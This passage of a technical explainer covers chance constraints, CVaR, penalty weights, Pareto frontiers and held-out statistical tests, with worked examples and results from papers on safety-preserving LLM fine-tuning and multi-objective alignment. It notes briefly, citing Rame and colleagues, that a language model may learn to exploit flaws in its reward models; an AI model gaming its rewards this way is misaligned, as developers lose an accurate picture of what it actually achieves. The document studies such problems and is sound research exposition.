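Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but the theorem can hold without convexity. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019) studies the problem of choosing which power plants to switch on, which is non-convex because the decisions are yes-or-no. The paper shows that the theorem's proofs use convexity only to bound the number of support scenarios. If that number can be bounded another way, the theorem still holds for non-degenerate problems.

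Finding such a bound in advance requires some special structure. *Scenario approach for minmax optimization with emphasis on the nonconvex case* (2019) states that very little can be established in advance about non-convex functions in general, and considers more regular classes, such as smooth functions on bounded sets. In *Robust non-convex optimization with structured constraints*, Gallo, Falsone and colleagues obtain a bound when decision variables and uncertain variables are separable within the constraints.

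Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) instead propose assessing the guarantee after solving the problem, from the number of scenarios that suffice to reproduce the solution. Garatti and Campi later showed in *Non-convex scenario optimization* that the main results of this "wait-and-judge" theory also hold without convexity.

A simple bound of this type follows from Boole's inequality. Call a subset of the scenarios a support list if solving the problem with that subset alone gives the same solution, and let s be its size. For any s positions in the data, chosen before anyone sees the data, the other N − s scenarios act as a test set for the solution built from those s. If that solution's violation rate exceeds α, it satisfies all N − s constraints with probability at most (1 − α)^(N−s). There are C(N, s) possible choices of positions. Giving each possible s an equal share δ/N of the failure probability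 leads to

α(s) = 1 − [δ / (N C(N, s))]^(1/(N−s)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the violation rate is at most α(s), where s is the number of scenarios that the solution turns out to depend on. With 1,000 scenarios and δ = 0.05, a solution that depends on three of them has a violation rate of at most 2.9%, compared with 0.63% under the convex theorem. The bound rises to 6.2% for a solution that depends on ten scenarios and 31% for one that depends on 100.

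The number of parameters doesn't appear in this formula, which looks promising for large models. But the user has to find a short support list. In a convex problem, the list usually consists of the scenarios whose constraints hold with equality at the solution. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) explains that in a non-convex problem the list may include other scenarios, because removing one can make a better solution possible elsewhere. A list that is longer than necessary still gives a valid but weaker bound. *Scen-Opt* (2026), a software toolbox that calculates these quantities, is for convex problems.

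The theory is poorly suited to ordinary network training. Each example usually moves the weights a little, so reproducing the trained network requires the whole training set. Then s = N, and the theory gives no useful bound on the violation rate.

### The average of the worst cases

Training by gradient descent has a more basic difficulty with chance constraints. The share of cases that break a limit changes in jumps, and between jumps its gradient is zero. A common substitute is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of g over the worst α share of cases:

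CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(0, g − t)]/α }.

If CVaR is at most zero, the violation rate is at most α. Otherwise g would be positive in every case in the worst α share, and its average over those cases, which is the CVaR, would also be positive. CVaR is also convex in θ whenever g is, whereas the violation rate is generally not convex.

The CVaR constraint is stricter than the chance constraint it replaces. For normal errors, it raises the factor from 1.645 to 2.063. The slope 0.95 overrates only 2% of group B by more than two points, which is within the permitted 5%. But the average overrating among the worst 5% is 2.01 points, so the line narrowly fails a CVaR limit of two. Some users will want the extra strictness, since a chance constraint treats an error of 2.1 points the same as one of ten. Thomas and colleagues object that risk-sensitive methods, including those based on CVaR,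 typically give no practical guarantee about the solutions they return. This objection holds when CVaR is calculated on the training data with no added margin, because a sample estimate can differ from the true value.

### Limiting how many safety examples get worse

Fine-tuning a language model for a new task often also makes it more willing to answer harmful requests. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses a chance constraint to limit this effect. For each example i in a safety dataset of prompts with safe responses, Δᵢ is the increase in the safe response's negative log-likelihood since before fine-tuning, so a larger Δᵢ means that the response has become less likely. The constraint allows at most a share α of the examples to have Δᵢ > τ, where τ is the largest acceptable deterioration.

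They begin by proving that a limit on the mean does not keep the share of examples that deteriorate by more than τ below α. If the mean deterioration is limited to ε and ατ < ε, a share α of the examples can deteriorate by slightly more than τ while the rest stay at zero. The mean is then slightly above ατ, which can still be below ε. For example, with ε = 0.02 and τ = 0.1, 15% of the examples could deteriorate by 0.13 each, and the mean would be only 0.0195. The problem is worse if improvements count as negative deterioration. If 20% of the examples deteriorate by 1 and the other 80% improve by 0.25, the mean is zero.

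The condition ατ < ε matters, however. If ε, the limit on the mean, is at most ατ and improvements count as zero, then limiting the mean also controls frequency, because Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds τ with probability at most its mean divided by τ) limits the share above τ to α.

To obtain a constraint with usable gradients, Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count of violations with a function that is never smaller. In their experiments this is a ramp:

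g(θ) = (1/n) Σ max(0, 1 + β(Δᵢ − τ)) − α ≤ 0,

where n is the number of safety examples and β sets the ramp's steepness. Each example above the threshold contributes more than 1 to the sum and no example contributes less than 0, so satisfying this constraint keeps the share of violations within α. The constraint is closely related to CVaR. Fixing t at −1/β in the CVaR formula, instead of minimising over it, gives the same condition.

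The main experiments use τ = 0.1, β = 10 and α = 0.05. Since βτ = 1, the ramp simplifies to 10 max(0, Δᵢ), and the constraint becomes

(1/n) Σ max(0, Δᵢ) ≤ 0.005.

This is a limit on a mean, with improvements counted as zero. The value 0.005 is exactly ατ, the largest mean limit for which Markov's inequality guarantees the frequency limit. The experiments therefore test a very strict mean limit that implies the frequency limit, rather than comparing the two kinds of limit as the theory suggests.

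### Correcting each training step

Entesari and Fazlyab enforce the constraint by adapting the control barrier condition that keeps a machine out of unsafe states. Here the moving object is the vector of weights. Let L be the loss on the new task. An ordinary training step goes in the direction −∇L. The method chooses the nearest direction v for which

∇g·v ≤ −κg.

As with the cart and the wall, the condition tightens towards the boundary, where g may not rise at all. Beyond the boundary, g must fall. The solution is the projection formula for a single linear constraint:

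v = −∇L − λ∇g, where λ = max(0, (κg − ∇g·∇L)/‖∇g‖²).

Suppose −∇L = (1, 0), ∇g = (0.6, 0.8) and the weights are exactly on the boundary. The ordinary step would raise g at a rate of 0.6, so λ = 0.6 and the corrected direction is (0.64, −0.48), which keeps g constant to first order. The method computes λ afresh at every step, unlike a Lagrange multiplier that builds up over many violations.

The experiments set κ to the inverse of the learning rate. With plain gradient steps, this requires the linear estimate of g after the next step to be at most zero. The proof that the weights stay inside the permitted set assumes that they move continuously and that g and its gradient are known exactly. In practice, training takes finite steps, and the experiments use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step, so the weights may not move in the corrected direction.

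Sampling noise is also a problem, because each step estimates g from only ten safety examples. If 5% of the full dataset were above the threshold, 60% of such batches would contain none of those examples, and the constraint could appear satisfied. With the settings above, one example at the threshold would bring the batch average to 0.1, twice the limit. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that this noise can lead to violations and propose adding a buffer ρ to g when computing the correction, but ρ is not among the three hyperparameters they list for the method. The algorithm also returns the final weights without checking the constraint on the whole safety dataset.

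Even if enforced perfectly, the constraint would cover only the 5,000 examples in that dataset. It provides no guarantee for new prompts, and the method has no δ. The constraint also applies to the likelihood of recorded responses, not to the responses the model generates for users. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge this last limitation and suggest scoring the model's own responses with a reward model in future work.

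### Results on new prompts

In the experiments, Entesari and Fazlyab first trained three open models on safe responses, then fine-tuned them on task data that contained harmful examples. They tested each model on 700 held-out harmful prompts, and a moderation classifier judged the responses. The table shows the results for the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-4B, at the heaviest contamination tested. SST-2 tests whether a model can tell positive from negative sentiment, and GSM8K contains school maths problems. SafeGrad, AsFT and SafeLoRA are earlier defences that adjust the gradients or the weight changes. The figures for the fine-tuned models are averages over three runs.

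| Method | Harmful responses, SST-2 | Accuracy, SST-2 | Harmful responses, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before task training | 35.0% | 94.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| SafeGrad | 44.5% | 96.7% | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| AsFT | 37.1% | 95.2% | 34.8% | 13.8% |
| SafeLoRA | 36.3% | 95.2% | 35.8% | 13.5% |
| Chance-constrained | 34.0% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

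On SST-2, the chance-constrained method kept harm at its earlier level and lost less than two points of accuracy. On GSM8K it lost much more, though it was still more accurate than the other two methods that kept harm low. That advantage is uncertain because the standard deviation of its accuracy across runs was 11 points. In a separate comparison with a Lagrangian version of the same constraint, its GSM8K accuracy was only 14.0%. Entesari and Fazlyab describe the competing methods, at about that accuracy, as failing to learn the task. The Lagrangian version had similar accuracy but produced more harmful responses (38.0% against 30.3%). The correction roughly doubles the time per training step.

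When Entesari and Fazlyab varied the permitted share α from 0.01 to 0.2 on SST-2, the rate of harmful responses stayed between 30.0% and 32.0%, with no trend. Setting α therefore doesn't control the rate of harm that users would see. None of the experiments combines the same gradient correction with a plain limit on average deterioration, so it is unclear whether the better results come from the form of the constraint or from how the method enforces it.

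The results for all three models depend heavily on the starting point. The ranges in the next table cover the two tasks above and a third, sorting news articles by topic.

| Model | Original model | After safety training | After ordinary fine-tuning | After chance-constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.0% | 35.0% | 54.5–63.7% | 34.0–36.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.4% | 54.6% | 67.0–68.1% | 53.6–54.8% |
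| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.6% | 89.4–91.5% | 77.6–79.4% |

The method consistently brought the rate of harmful responses back to about its level before task training. But for two of the models, the preceding safety training had increased that rate, and the constraint preserved the higher level. The Llama model gave harmful responses to more than three quarters of the prompts, which the constraint allows because it limits only how much worse a model gets during task training.

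The method preserved safety less well in models that were safer to begin with. Entesari and Fazlyab also applied it to models trained with Antibody, a different safety training procedure that left the rates of harmful responses at 20.4%, 22.4% and 42.6%. With the same settings for τ, β and α, these rates rose by 12 to 22 percentage points across all nine combinations of model and task. They conclude that the likelihood of recorded safe responses doesn't fully capture the extra safety that Antibody provides, and suggest that these models probably need a smaller τ.

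## Multi-objective optimisation and penalty weights

So far the employer has had to set a limit, 0.1, before training. A common alternative in machine learning is to penalise unfairness. The program minimises the prediction error plus a fixed weight times the gap between the groups, and the user accepts whatever gap results. The user can raise or lower the weight, so this seems a flexible way to get any level of safety they want.

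### A price for unfairness

With a fixed penalty, the employer's program minimises

MSE + λ|d|.

For slopes below 1, |d| is 2(1 − θ₁). Setting the derivative 4(θ₁ − 1) + 2θ₁ − 2λ to zero gives

θ₁ = (2 + λ)/3

for λ below 1. At λ = 1 the slope reaches 1 and the gap disappears. A higher weight changes nothing further, because a steeper line would increase both the error and the gap.

| Weight λ | Slope θ₁ | Gap \|d\| | Mean squared error |
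|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.425 | 0.808 | 0.383 | 0.727 |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.9075 |
| 1.7 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |

An employer who wants a gap of at most 0.1 needs a penalty weight of 0.85. Halving the weight leaves a gap almost four times the limit, and doubling it reduces accuracy to achieve more fairness than the employer asked for.

In the 2017 preprint, Thomas and colleagues give the same warning about a factor of two, with different numbers. The smallest adequate weight is 4.0 in a figure caption and 4.9 in the text. Neither value follows from the printed objective, under which any weight above 1 removes the gap. A penalty on d² would need a weight of 4.25, and halving or doubling that weight would have roughly the effects they describe. Their experiment may therefore have squared the gap.

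The weight of 0.85 is specific to this problem. If the employer recorded aptitudes and résumé scores on a scale ten times as wide, the squared error would grow a hundredfold and the gap tenfold, and the right weight would be 8.5. The right weight also depends on the noise. If the variance of the noise in résumé scores were 2 instead of 1, a weight of 0.85 would give a slope of 0.71 and a gap of 0.575, and the employer would need a weight of 1.8. A limit of 0.1 on the gap means the same thing at either noise level. Thomas and colleagues' main usability argument is that a user can understand ε, which is in units of prediction error, without analysing the data first.

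Users therefore tend to find the weight by trial and error, and each trial is a full training run. In one experiment, Ramirez and colleagues wanted a network for recognising handwritten digits to keep at most half of its connections active, give or take a percentage point. A weight of 0.001 left 84.5% active and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. After five more runs with weights between these two, a weight of 0.221 left 50.5% active.

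They also object that a weight makes it easy to relax a requirement unnoticed. Lowering a weight from 0.85 to 0.425 has nearly the same effect on the employer's line as raising a stated limit from 0.1 to 0.4, but it looks like routine tuning, whereas raising the limit is a visible decision that someone may have to defend.

### The Pareto frontier

A more systematic approach is to find all the sensible trade-offs before choosing one. One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of solutions that no other solution dominates.

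For the employer, the frontier consists of the lines with slopes from 2/3 to 1. A slope of 0.5 is not on it, because the least-squares line has both a smaller error (0.667 against 0.75) and a smaller gap (0.667 against 1). A slope of 1.05 meets the limit of 0.1, but the slope 0.95 has the same gap and a lower error. Along the frontier, the error depends on the gap as follows:

MSE = 1 − |d| + ¾|d|².

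Only slopes from 0.95 to 1 are both on the frontier and within the limit, so 85% of the frontier, measured by slope, is too unfair for this employer. The least-squares line is also on the frontier, because no line predicts better. Pareto optimality therefore doesn't show that a solution is acceptable, and someone still has to pick a point on the frontier. Thomas and colleagues argue that this choice amounts to choosing λ.

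That is true of weighted sums, but another standard method of multi-objective optimisation, the ε-constraint method, minimises one objective while bounding the others. For the employer, this means minimising the squared error subject to |d| ≤ 0.1, which gives the slope 0.95 directly. Lagrangian training tries to solve the same problem. The usability objection doesn't apply to the ε-constraint method because the user chooses the bound ε, as Thomas and colleagues recommend.

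### Trade-offs that no weight can reach

The employer's frontier is convex, meaning that it bends towards the corner where both error and gap are low. Every point on such a frontier minimises the weighted sum of error and gap for some weight. On frontiers that bend the opposite way, a weighted sum can miss most of the available trade-offs.

The earlier example of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.3, on which plain Lagrangian training oscillated, shows why. Every x between 0 and π/2 is on the Pareto frontier, because increasing x lowers the cosine but raises the sine. Plotted against each other, the cosine and sine trace a quarter circle that bulges away from the corner where both are small.

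For a weight λ, the sum cos x + λ sin x equals 1 at x = 0, λ at x = π/2, and about 0.954 + 0.3λ at the constrained answer, x ≈ 0.305. The sum is lower at the constrained answer than at x = 0 only if λ is below about 0.154, and lower than at x = π/2 only if λ is above about 1.36, so no weight makes the constrained answer the minimum.

Ramirez and colleagues prove the same for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. The sum is concave in x for any λ ≥ 0, so its minimum is always at an end of the range. Setting λ to about 0.314, the Lagrange multiplier at the constrained solution, doesn't help either, because the sum is then highest at x = 0.305.

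In general, minimising a weighted sum can find a point only if no mixture of other achievable results does better on that sum. Here, the mixture of π/2 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest has an average cosine of 0.7, below 0.954, but it isn't a single solution that a user can deploy. Bounding one objective can find the points that a weighted sum misses, provided that the program can solve the bounded problem. Users can't easily tell whether a weighted sum is missing points near the limit, because checking the shape of the frontier there means finding the solutions there, which is the problem they were trying to avoid.

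How often this matters for neural networks is an empirical question. Their losses are rarely convex in the network weights, but the trade-off curve between two average scores can still be convex.

### The right weight, and still no confidence

Suppose the employer knows that the right weight is 0.85 and trains on 1,000 applicants. The program can only minimise the sample error plus 0.85 times the sample gap. Across training sets, the true d of the resulting line varies around −0.10 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the line breaks the limit about half the time.

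A cautious employer might double the weight to 1.7. This forces the sample gap to zero in practically every sample, and the slope becomes G_Y/G_X, where G_Y and G_X are again the gaps in sample mean aptitudes and résumé scores. The true value is then

d = 2(G_Y/G_X − 1) ≈ −(G_X − G_Y),

since G_X is close to 2. Each résumé score is an aptitude plus noise, so G_X − G_Y is the difference between the average noise in the two groups. With 500 applicants in each, its standard deviation is √(1/500 + 1/500) = 2/√1000, or about 0.063. The limit of 0.1 is 1.58 standard deviations from zero, and a normal variable lands further out than that about 11% of the time.

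So the line looks fair on the training data, but its true gap exceeds 0.1 for one training set in nine. A higher weight cannot help, because the sample gap is already zero. Thomas and colleagues also note that, with small data sets in general, a solution can have a sample gap of zero and still discriminate substantially.

The failure rate falls as the employer gets more data, from 48% with 200 applicants to 5% with about 1,540 and practically zero with 10,000. Someone who knew these rates could use a large weight as a quasi-Seldonian method whenever there are at least 1,540 applicants. However, calculating the rates requires knowing the noise in the résumé scores, and the program's output doesn't show whether the failure rate is 48% or 5%.

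With 1,000 applicants, the Seldonian algorithm always returned No Solution Found, while optimising with the large penalty weight returned a line that was acceptable 89% of the time. An employer who must use some line may reasonably prefer the second method, but should know that its line is unacceptable 11% of the time.

### Several objectives for one language model

Developers of language models must also balance several aims, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Typically, a separate reward model, trained on human preferences, scores outputs on each aim. The direct approach is to train the language model on a fixed weighted sum of these scores, but every new set of weights requires another training run.

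Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed a way to cover the frontier with less training. They fine-tune a separate copy of one pre-trained model for each reward, then average the copies' parameters using non-negative coefficients that sum to 1. Changing the coefficients produces new models without further training, and the user picks the coefficients that score best on validation examples.

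Mixing parameters is exact in the employer example. The most accurate line has slope 2/3 and the fairest has slope 1. A mixture with share w of the fairest has slope (2 + w)/3, so the mixtures cover the whole frontier, and w = 0.85 gives slope 0.95. Mixing parameters can also reach points that weighted sums miss. In the example with cos x and sin x, the weighted averages of 0 and π/2 include every x on the frontier.

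Averaging the parameters of neural networks is not guaranteed to give a sensible model. Rame and colleagues therefore take as working hypotheses that a mixture scores at least as well on each reward as the corresponding average of the copies' scores, and that the mixtures make up the Pareto frontier. They prove approximate versions for a simplified case with quadratic rewards, and otherwise rely on experiments. The hypotheses depend on the copies staying close together, which a shared pre-trained starting point encourages, and they do not hold for networks trained from scratch.

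In one experiment, they trained LLaMA-7b, a language model with seven billion parameters, to summarise text, using one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They compared the mixtures with models trained on weighted sums of the two rewards. Their measure was hypervolume, which they defined as the area between the frontier and an ideal point, so lower is better. The mixtures scored 0.367 against 0.340 for the weighted sums on news articles, and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts, so two training runs did about as well as many. The frontier also lay above the straight line joining the two specialised models. Unlike the quarter circle, this shape suits weighted sums, which may therefore have missed few of the possible trade-offs between these rewards.

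Later work varies how the objectives are combined. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the bounding method, which maximises a primary objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds, to language models. The models learn from people's choices between pairs of responses, without a separate numerical reward for each response. The resulting 1.3-billion-parameter models earned higher rewards than the comparison models and Pareto-dominated them.

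*SPA* (2025) instead ranks the objectives by priority, with harmlessness first and helpfulness second. In a strict ordering, no gain in helpfulness can justify any loss of harmlessness. If the employer ranked fairness strictly above accuracy, they would always choose slope 1, even though accepting a gap of 0.1 would reduce the squared error by 9%. *SPA* approximates this ordering by comparing pairs of answers on both criteria and training on those pairs.

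*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) criticises earlier methods for only moving along a fixed frontier. Its method, MORA, rewrites single-objective training prompts to involve several objectives. Training for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness one after another improved individual scores by 5% to 12.4%, while training for all three at once raised the overall reward by 4.6% on average.

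A frontier can move because it depends on the data and the training procedure as well as on the objectives. If résumés stated each applicant's group, the employer could use separate lines for A and B, and its frontier would shift a long way. Improving the frontier can help more than choosing carefully among the points on the old one.

These studies mainly measure how good the trade-offs are on average. *Beyond Compromise* (2026), which trains for harmlessness, humour and helpfulness together, uses four typical measures:

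- Hypervolume, here defined so that higher is better, summarises the quality of the whole frontier.
- Maximum spread captures how wide a range of trade-offs the method covers.
- Preference compliance assesses whether the results follow the weights the user asked for.
- Inverted generational distance is the average distance from points on a reference frontier to the nearest solution found.

A method could do well on all four measures and still often return a model that breaks a particular user's limit on harm, because none of them measures how often the method fails across training sets. An overall average can also hide a loss on one objective if another improves. The rewards are only estimates of what people want, and Rame and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to exploit flaws in the rewards.

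### When trading is the right approach

Weights and frontiers are still useful tools, because many qualities of a model are preferences, and a small loss in one can be worth a large gain in another. A developer who wants shorter summaries, for example, has no reason to treat 100 words as acceptable and 101 as a failure. Ramirez and colleagues, who argue strongly for constraints, accept that penalties suit soft preferences and proxy measures with no clear threshold.

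A frontier is also useful to someone who doesn't yet know what limit to set. Reducing the employer's gap from 0.667 to 0.567 adds 0.0075 to the squared error, but reducing it from 0.1 to 0 adds 0.0925, about twelve times as much. An employer who has seen these figures might choose a limit of 0.1 or 0.2 for good reasons, instead of having to guess one at the outset. The frontier is estimated from a sample, however, so the chosen point still needs to be checked on fresh data. Pareto Testing, described in the next section, adds that check.

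Rame and colleagues point out that engineers who fix the weights before training choose the trade-off for everyone, and users may never learn what it was. Offering a menu of models with different trade-offs moves that decision to after training, when people can compare actual models. But the menu for a language model may include a version trained for helpfulness alone. Rame and colleagues support letting users personalise a model only within bounds, which again requires a limit that nobody can trade away.

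### Multi-Objective SPIBB

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Thomas, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) combines weights with such limits and presents its method as a Seldonian algorithm. SPIBB, or Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping, is an earlier method for a single objective.

The setting is reinforcement learning from records. A baseline policy θ₀, such as doctors' current practice, has produced a data set of past decisions and outcomes, and the algorithm must find a better policy without trying anything new. There are several rewards. Write Jₖ(θ) for the expected total of reward k under policy θ, with later rewards discounted. The user provides a weight λₖ for each reward, and the algorithm tries to

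maximise Σ λₖJₖ(θ), subject to Jₖ(θ) > Jₖ(θ₀) − ζ for every k,

where the constraints must hold together with probability above 1 − δ, and ζ is a small tolerance. The weights express what the user would like to improve, and the constraints protect every objective even if the user chooses the weights badly. The baseline also supplies the limits, so the user doesn't have to know what levels are achievable.

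Applying the limit to the weighted total would not be enough, because a large gain on one objective could offset a loss on another. In the paper's medical experiment, one policy raised the estimated survival score by 33 points and a penalty for rarely used treatments by 14. With equal weights, the total improved by 19 points, although the policy did worse than the doctors' on the treatment penalty.

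The algorithm first estimates from the records how each action changes the situation and what rewards follow. It then improves the policy step by step. In each state x, it chooses the probabilities θ(u|x) of the actions u that give the highest weighted value, subject to two restrictions:

- Σ e(x, u) |θ(u|x) − θ₀(u|x)| ≤ c, summed over the actions.
- Σ θ(u|x) Âₖ(x, u) ≥ 0 for every objective k, also summed over the actions.

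In the first restriction, e(x, u) is an error bound that shrinks as the records contain more cases of action u in state x, and c is a limit on the total deviation. The policy can change freely where data are plentiful but must stay close to the baseline where they are scarce. In the second, Âₖ(x, u) is the estimated advantage of an action, or how much better it is than the baseline's average choice in that state. This second restriction keeps the policy from scoring below the baseline on any objective in the estimated model.

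Suppose the baseline chooses equally often between two actions and c is 0.1. If e is 1 for both actions, the algorithm can move at most 5 percentage points of probability from one to the other. If e is 0.1, it can switch to the better action entirely. With 100 states, four actions and δ = 0.1, the paper's formula gives e ≈ √(157/N), where N is the number of times the action was recorded in that state. An error bound of 0.1 therefore requires about 15,700 records of a single action in a single state. Adding objectives requires very little extra data, because their number enters the formula only through a logarithm.

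The baseline always satisfies both restrictions, so the algorithm never has to return No Solution Found. With too little data, it stays at or near the baseline.

### What the bound covers

The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value in every state and for every objective falls below the baseline's by no more than

c v_max/(1 − γ),

where v_max is the largest possible value and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, this equals 100c v_max. A policy's value can't fall by more than 2v_max in any case, so the bound is informative only for c below 0.02. The main experiments with fixed settings used 0.01, 0.1 and 1. At 0.01, the theorem still allows a loss as large as v_max, and at the other two settings it allows anything. The low failure rates in the experiments are therefore measurements, and the theorem does little to explain them.

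Satija and colleagues also test an alternative that resembles the usual Seldonian procedure. It trains a policy on one part of the data and forms ten mixtures of that policy and the baseline. It then uses the other part of the data to check each mixture, with a t-test at confidence 1 − δ/n for each of the n objectives. It returns the best mixture that passes, or the baseline if none does. Their proof applies to a policy fixed before the test. Since the program tries up to ten on the same data, its failure rate could exceed δ, though the excess is probably small because the mixtures are so similar.

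### Results on grids and hospital records

The first experiments used 100 randomly generated grids, each with 100 cells. The policy had to reach a goal quickly while avoiding pits, and a run counted as a failure if the new policy was worse than the baseline at either task. With δ = 0.1, the methods compared as follows:

- Maximising the weighted sum alone failed often, however much data it had.
- Adding the restriction on estimated advantages, with no allowance for error, still failed often on small data sets but improved as the data grew.
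- Multi-Objective SPIBB and the version with a t-test kept their failure rates below 10% at every data set size, although SPIBB failed more often at c = 1 than at c = 0.1.

In the employer's example too, a weight alone does not enforce the limit, a constraint on the sample does not account for sampling error, and a margin addresses both. After the experimenters tuned c on a separate grid where they could see the true results, SPIBB improved on the baseline more than the t-test version did. With more than 17 objectives, both methods became so conservative that they could usually do no better than keep the baseline.

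The medical experiment used the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A policy chose doses of fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 otherwise. The other deducted 10 points for each treatment that doctors had given fewer than ten times to patients in a similar state. The table shows estimated averages for two choices of weights.

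| Policy | Survival score, weights (1, 0) | Rare-treatment penalty, weights (1, 0) | Survival score, weights (1, 1) | Rare-treatment penalty, weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors (baseline) | 64.8 | 13.6 | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Weighted sum | 97.7 | 27.6 | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| With estimated advantages | 91.6 | 15.2 | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| Multi-Objective SPIBB | 66.1 | 13.4 | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| Version with t-test | 66.0 | 13.4 | 86.4 | 2.6 |

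When the weights ignored rare treatments, only the last two methods kept the penalty from rising above the doctors' level, and they hardly improved survival. With equal weights, every method, including the plain weighted sum, did well on both objectives. Satija and colleagues call this a rare case because such weights are generally hard to find. The limits protected against a bad choice of weights, but a good choice still raised the survival score by about 20 points.

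The highest survival score, 97.7, is the least believable because it would require more than 97% of patients to survive, compared with 86% in the records. It probably reflects errors in estimating the effects of treatments that doctors seldom used. In 722 of the 750 states, doctors' usual choice was to give no vasopressors, yet a policy trained only for survival recommended them in 562 of those 722. The SPIBB policy with equal weights recommended them in 93.

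However, these results don't test the confidence level. For SPIBB in this experiment, Satija and colleagues set δ to 1, where the theorem gives no guarantee, and tuned c on validation data. With equal weights, SPIBB's scores match those they report with no limit on deviation. They warn that the estimates are only a proxy for what would happen to patients and that the policies are not ready for use in intensive care.

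## Held-out tests that add a guarantee to any training method

The safety test of a Seldonian algorithm can certify a model trained with projection layers, Lagrange multipliers or penalty weights, because it requires only that the model was fixed without using the test data.

Suppose the employer has 10,000 records and wants |d| ≤ 0.1 with δ = 0.05. The first three lines in the table come from training on 4,000 applicants, which leaves 6,000 for the test. The last is the slope the employer can choose without data if résumé scores are right on average within each group, which leaves all 10,000 for the test.

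| How the employer chose the line | Typical slope | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.667 | practically 0 |
| Lowest error with a sample gap of at most 0.1 | 0.95 | 11% |
| Penalty weight of 1.7 | 1.00 | 77% |
| Prior knowledge of a safe range | 0.984 | 93% |

Whatever the training method, a line that breaks the limit passes the test with probability at most 5%. The methods differ in how often they give the employer a line that passes.

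### How many cases a test needs

Take a limit on the violation rate, where each test case either fails or doesn't. If a model's true rate is above α, it gets through n independent cases without a failure with probability less than (1 − α)ⁿ. A test that requires no failures therefore needs

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / [−ln(1 − α)],

which is close to ln(1/δ)/α when α is small. With δ = 0.05, this means 59 cases for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1%, and about 3 million for one in a million.

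If the limit is on the average of a loss between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.05 from Hoeffding's inequality takes 600 cases, and a margin of 0.01 takes about 15,000.

These numbers don't depend on how many parameters the model has. A line with two coefficients and a language model with a billion weights both need 59 cases for the 5% limit, because training can't fit a model to cases it never used.

However, these are the smallest numbers of cases that protect the user from a bad model, and tests this small can reject good ones. A model that fails in 1% of cases gets through 59 cases without a failure only 55% of the time. Allowing some failures makes a good model more likely to pass but requires a larger test. The test needs 93 cases if it permits one failure, 124 if it permits two and 153 if it permits three. The same model passes the 153-case test 93% of the time.

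A model whose failure rate is close to the limit needs far more test cases to pass reliably. The employer's line with slope 0.95 is off by more than two points for 3.6% of applicants, which is within a 5% limit, but it passes the 59-case test only 12% of the time. With 1,000 cases the test can allow 38 failures, and the line still passes only about two thirds of the time.

### Several candidates and several attempts

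Developers usually try many settings for a model and keep the one that scores best, using methods such as grid search or Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) explain in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* that this tends to favour settings that look good by chance, so the best score comes with no guarantee.

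The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates. The chance that any bad candidate passes is then at most δ, by Boole's inequality. With 100 candidates, each must pass at 0.0005 instead of 0.05, which raises the number of failure-free cases needed from 59 to 149. All the candidates can share the same 149 cases. A million candidates would need only 328, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

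Retries create the same problem as the twenty unsafe candidates earlier. If a developer retrains after each failure and tests again on fresh data at δ = 0.05, the probability that at least one of 20 unsafe models passes can be as high as 64%.

A developer who doesn't know how many attempts to expect can halve the allowance each time, testing the first model at δ/2, the second at δ/4 and so on. These shares never add up to more than δ. For a limit of 5%, the first attempt needs 72 failure-free cases and the tenth needs 194.

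The developer can reuse the test data after a failed test if they learn only that the model failed. The next candidate is then the one they would have tried after any failure, so the divided δ covers every attempt on the same data. If they look at the individual failures and retrain to fix them, the next model depends on the test cases, and they need new ones.

### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, made these ideas into a general procedure for trained models. It leaves the weights alone and chooses a setting that controls how a program uses the model's output, such as the confidence below which a classifier declines to answer. Let ε be the limit on the average loss. The procedure has three steps:

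1. List the candidate settings, and for each one state the hypothesis that its true average loss is above ε.
2. Use held-out data to calculate a p-value for each hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the p-value is at or below any number u with probability at most u.
3. Certify settings with low p-values, using a correction that keeps the chance of certifying even one bad setting at or below δ.

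If no setting qualifies, the procedure abstains, as a Seldonian algorithm does when it returns NSF. Otherwise the user can pick any certified setting, and can compare the settings' performance on the same held-out data to choose one, because the guarantee covers all of them at once.

The method used to calculate the p-value can greatly affect how much data is needed. Suppose the limit is 0.10 and a setting has an average loss of 0.07 on 500 cases. The form of Hoeffding's inequality that gave the earlier figure of 600 cases gives a p-value of 0.41, far too high to certify the setting. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the smaller of two sharper bounds, a tighter form of Hoeffding's inequality and one due to Bentkus, and get 0.034. If each loss is either 0 or 1, the exact binomial probability is even lower, about 0.012.

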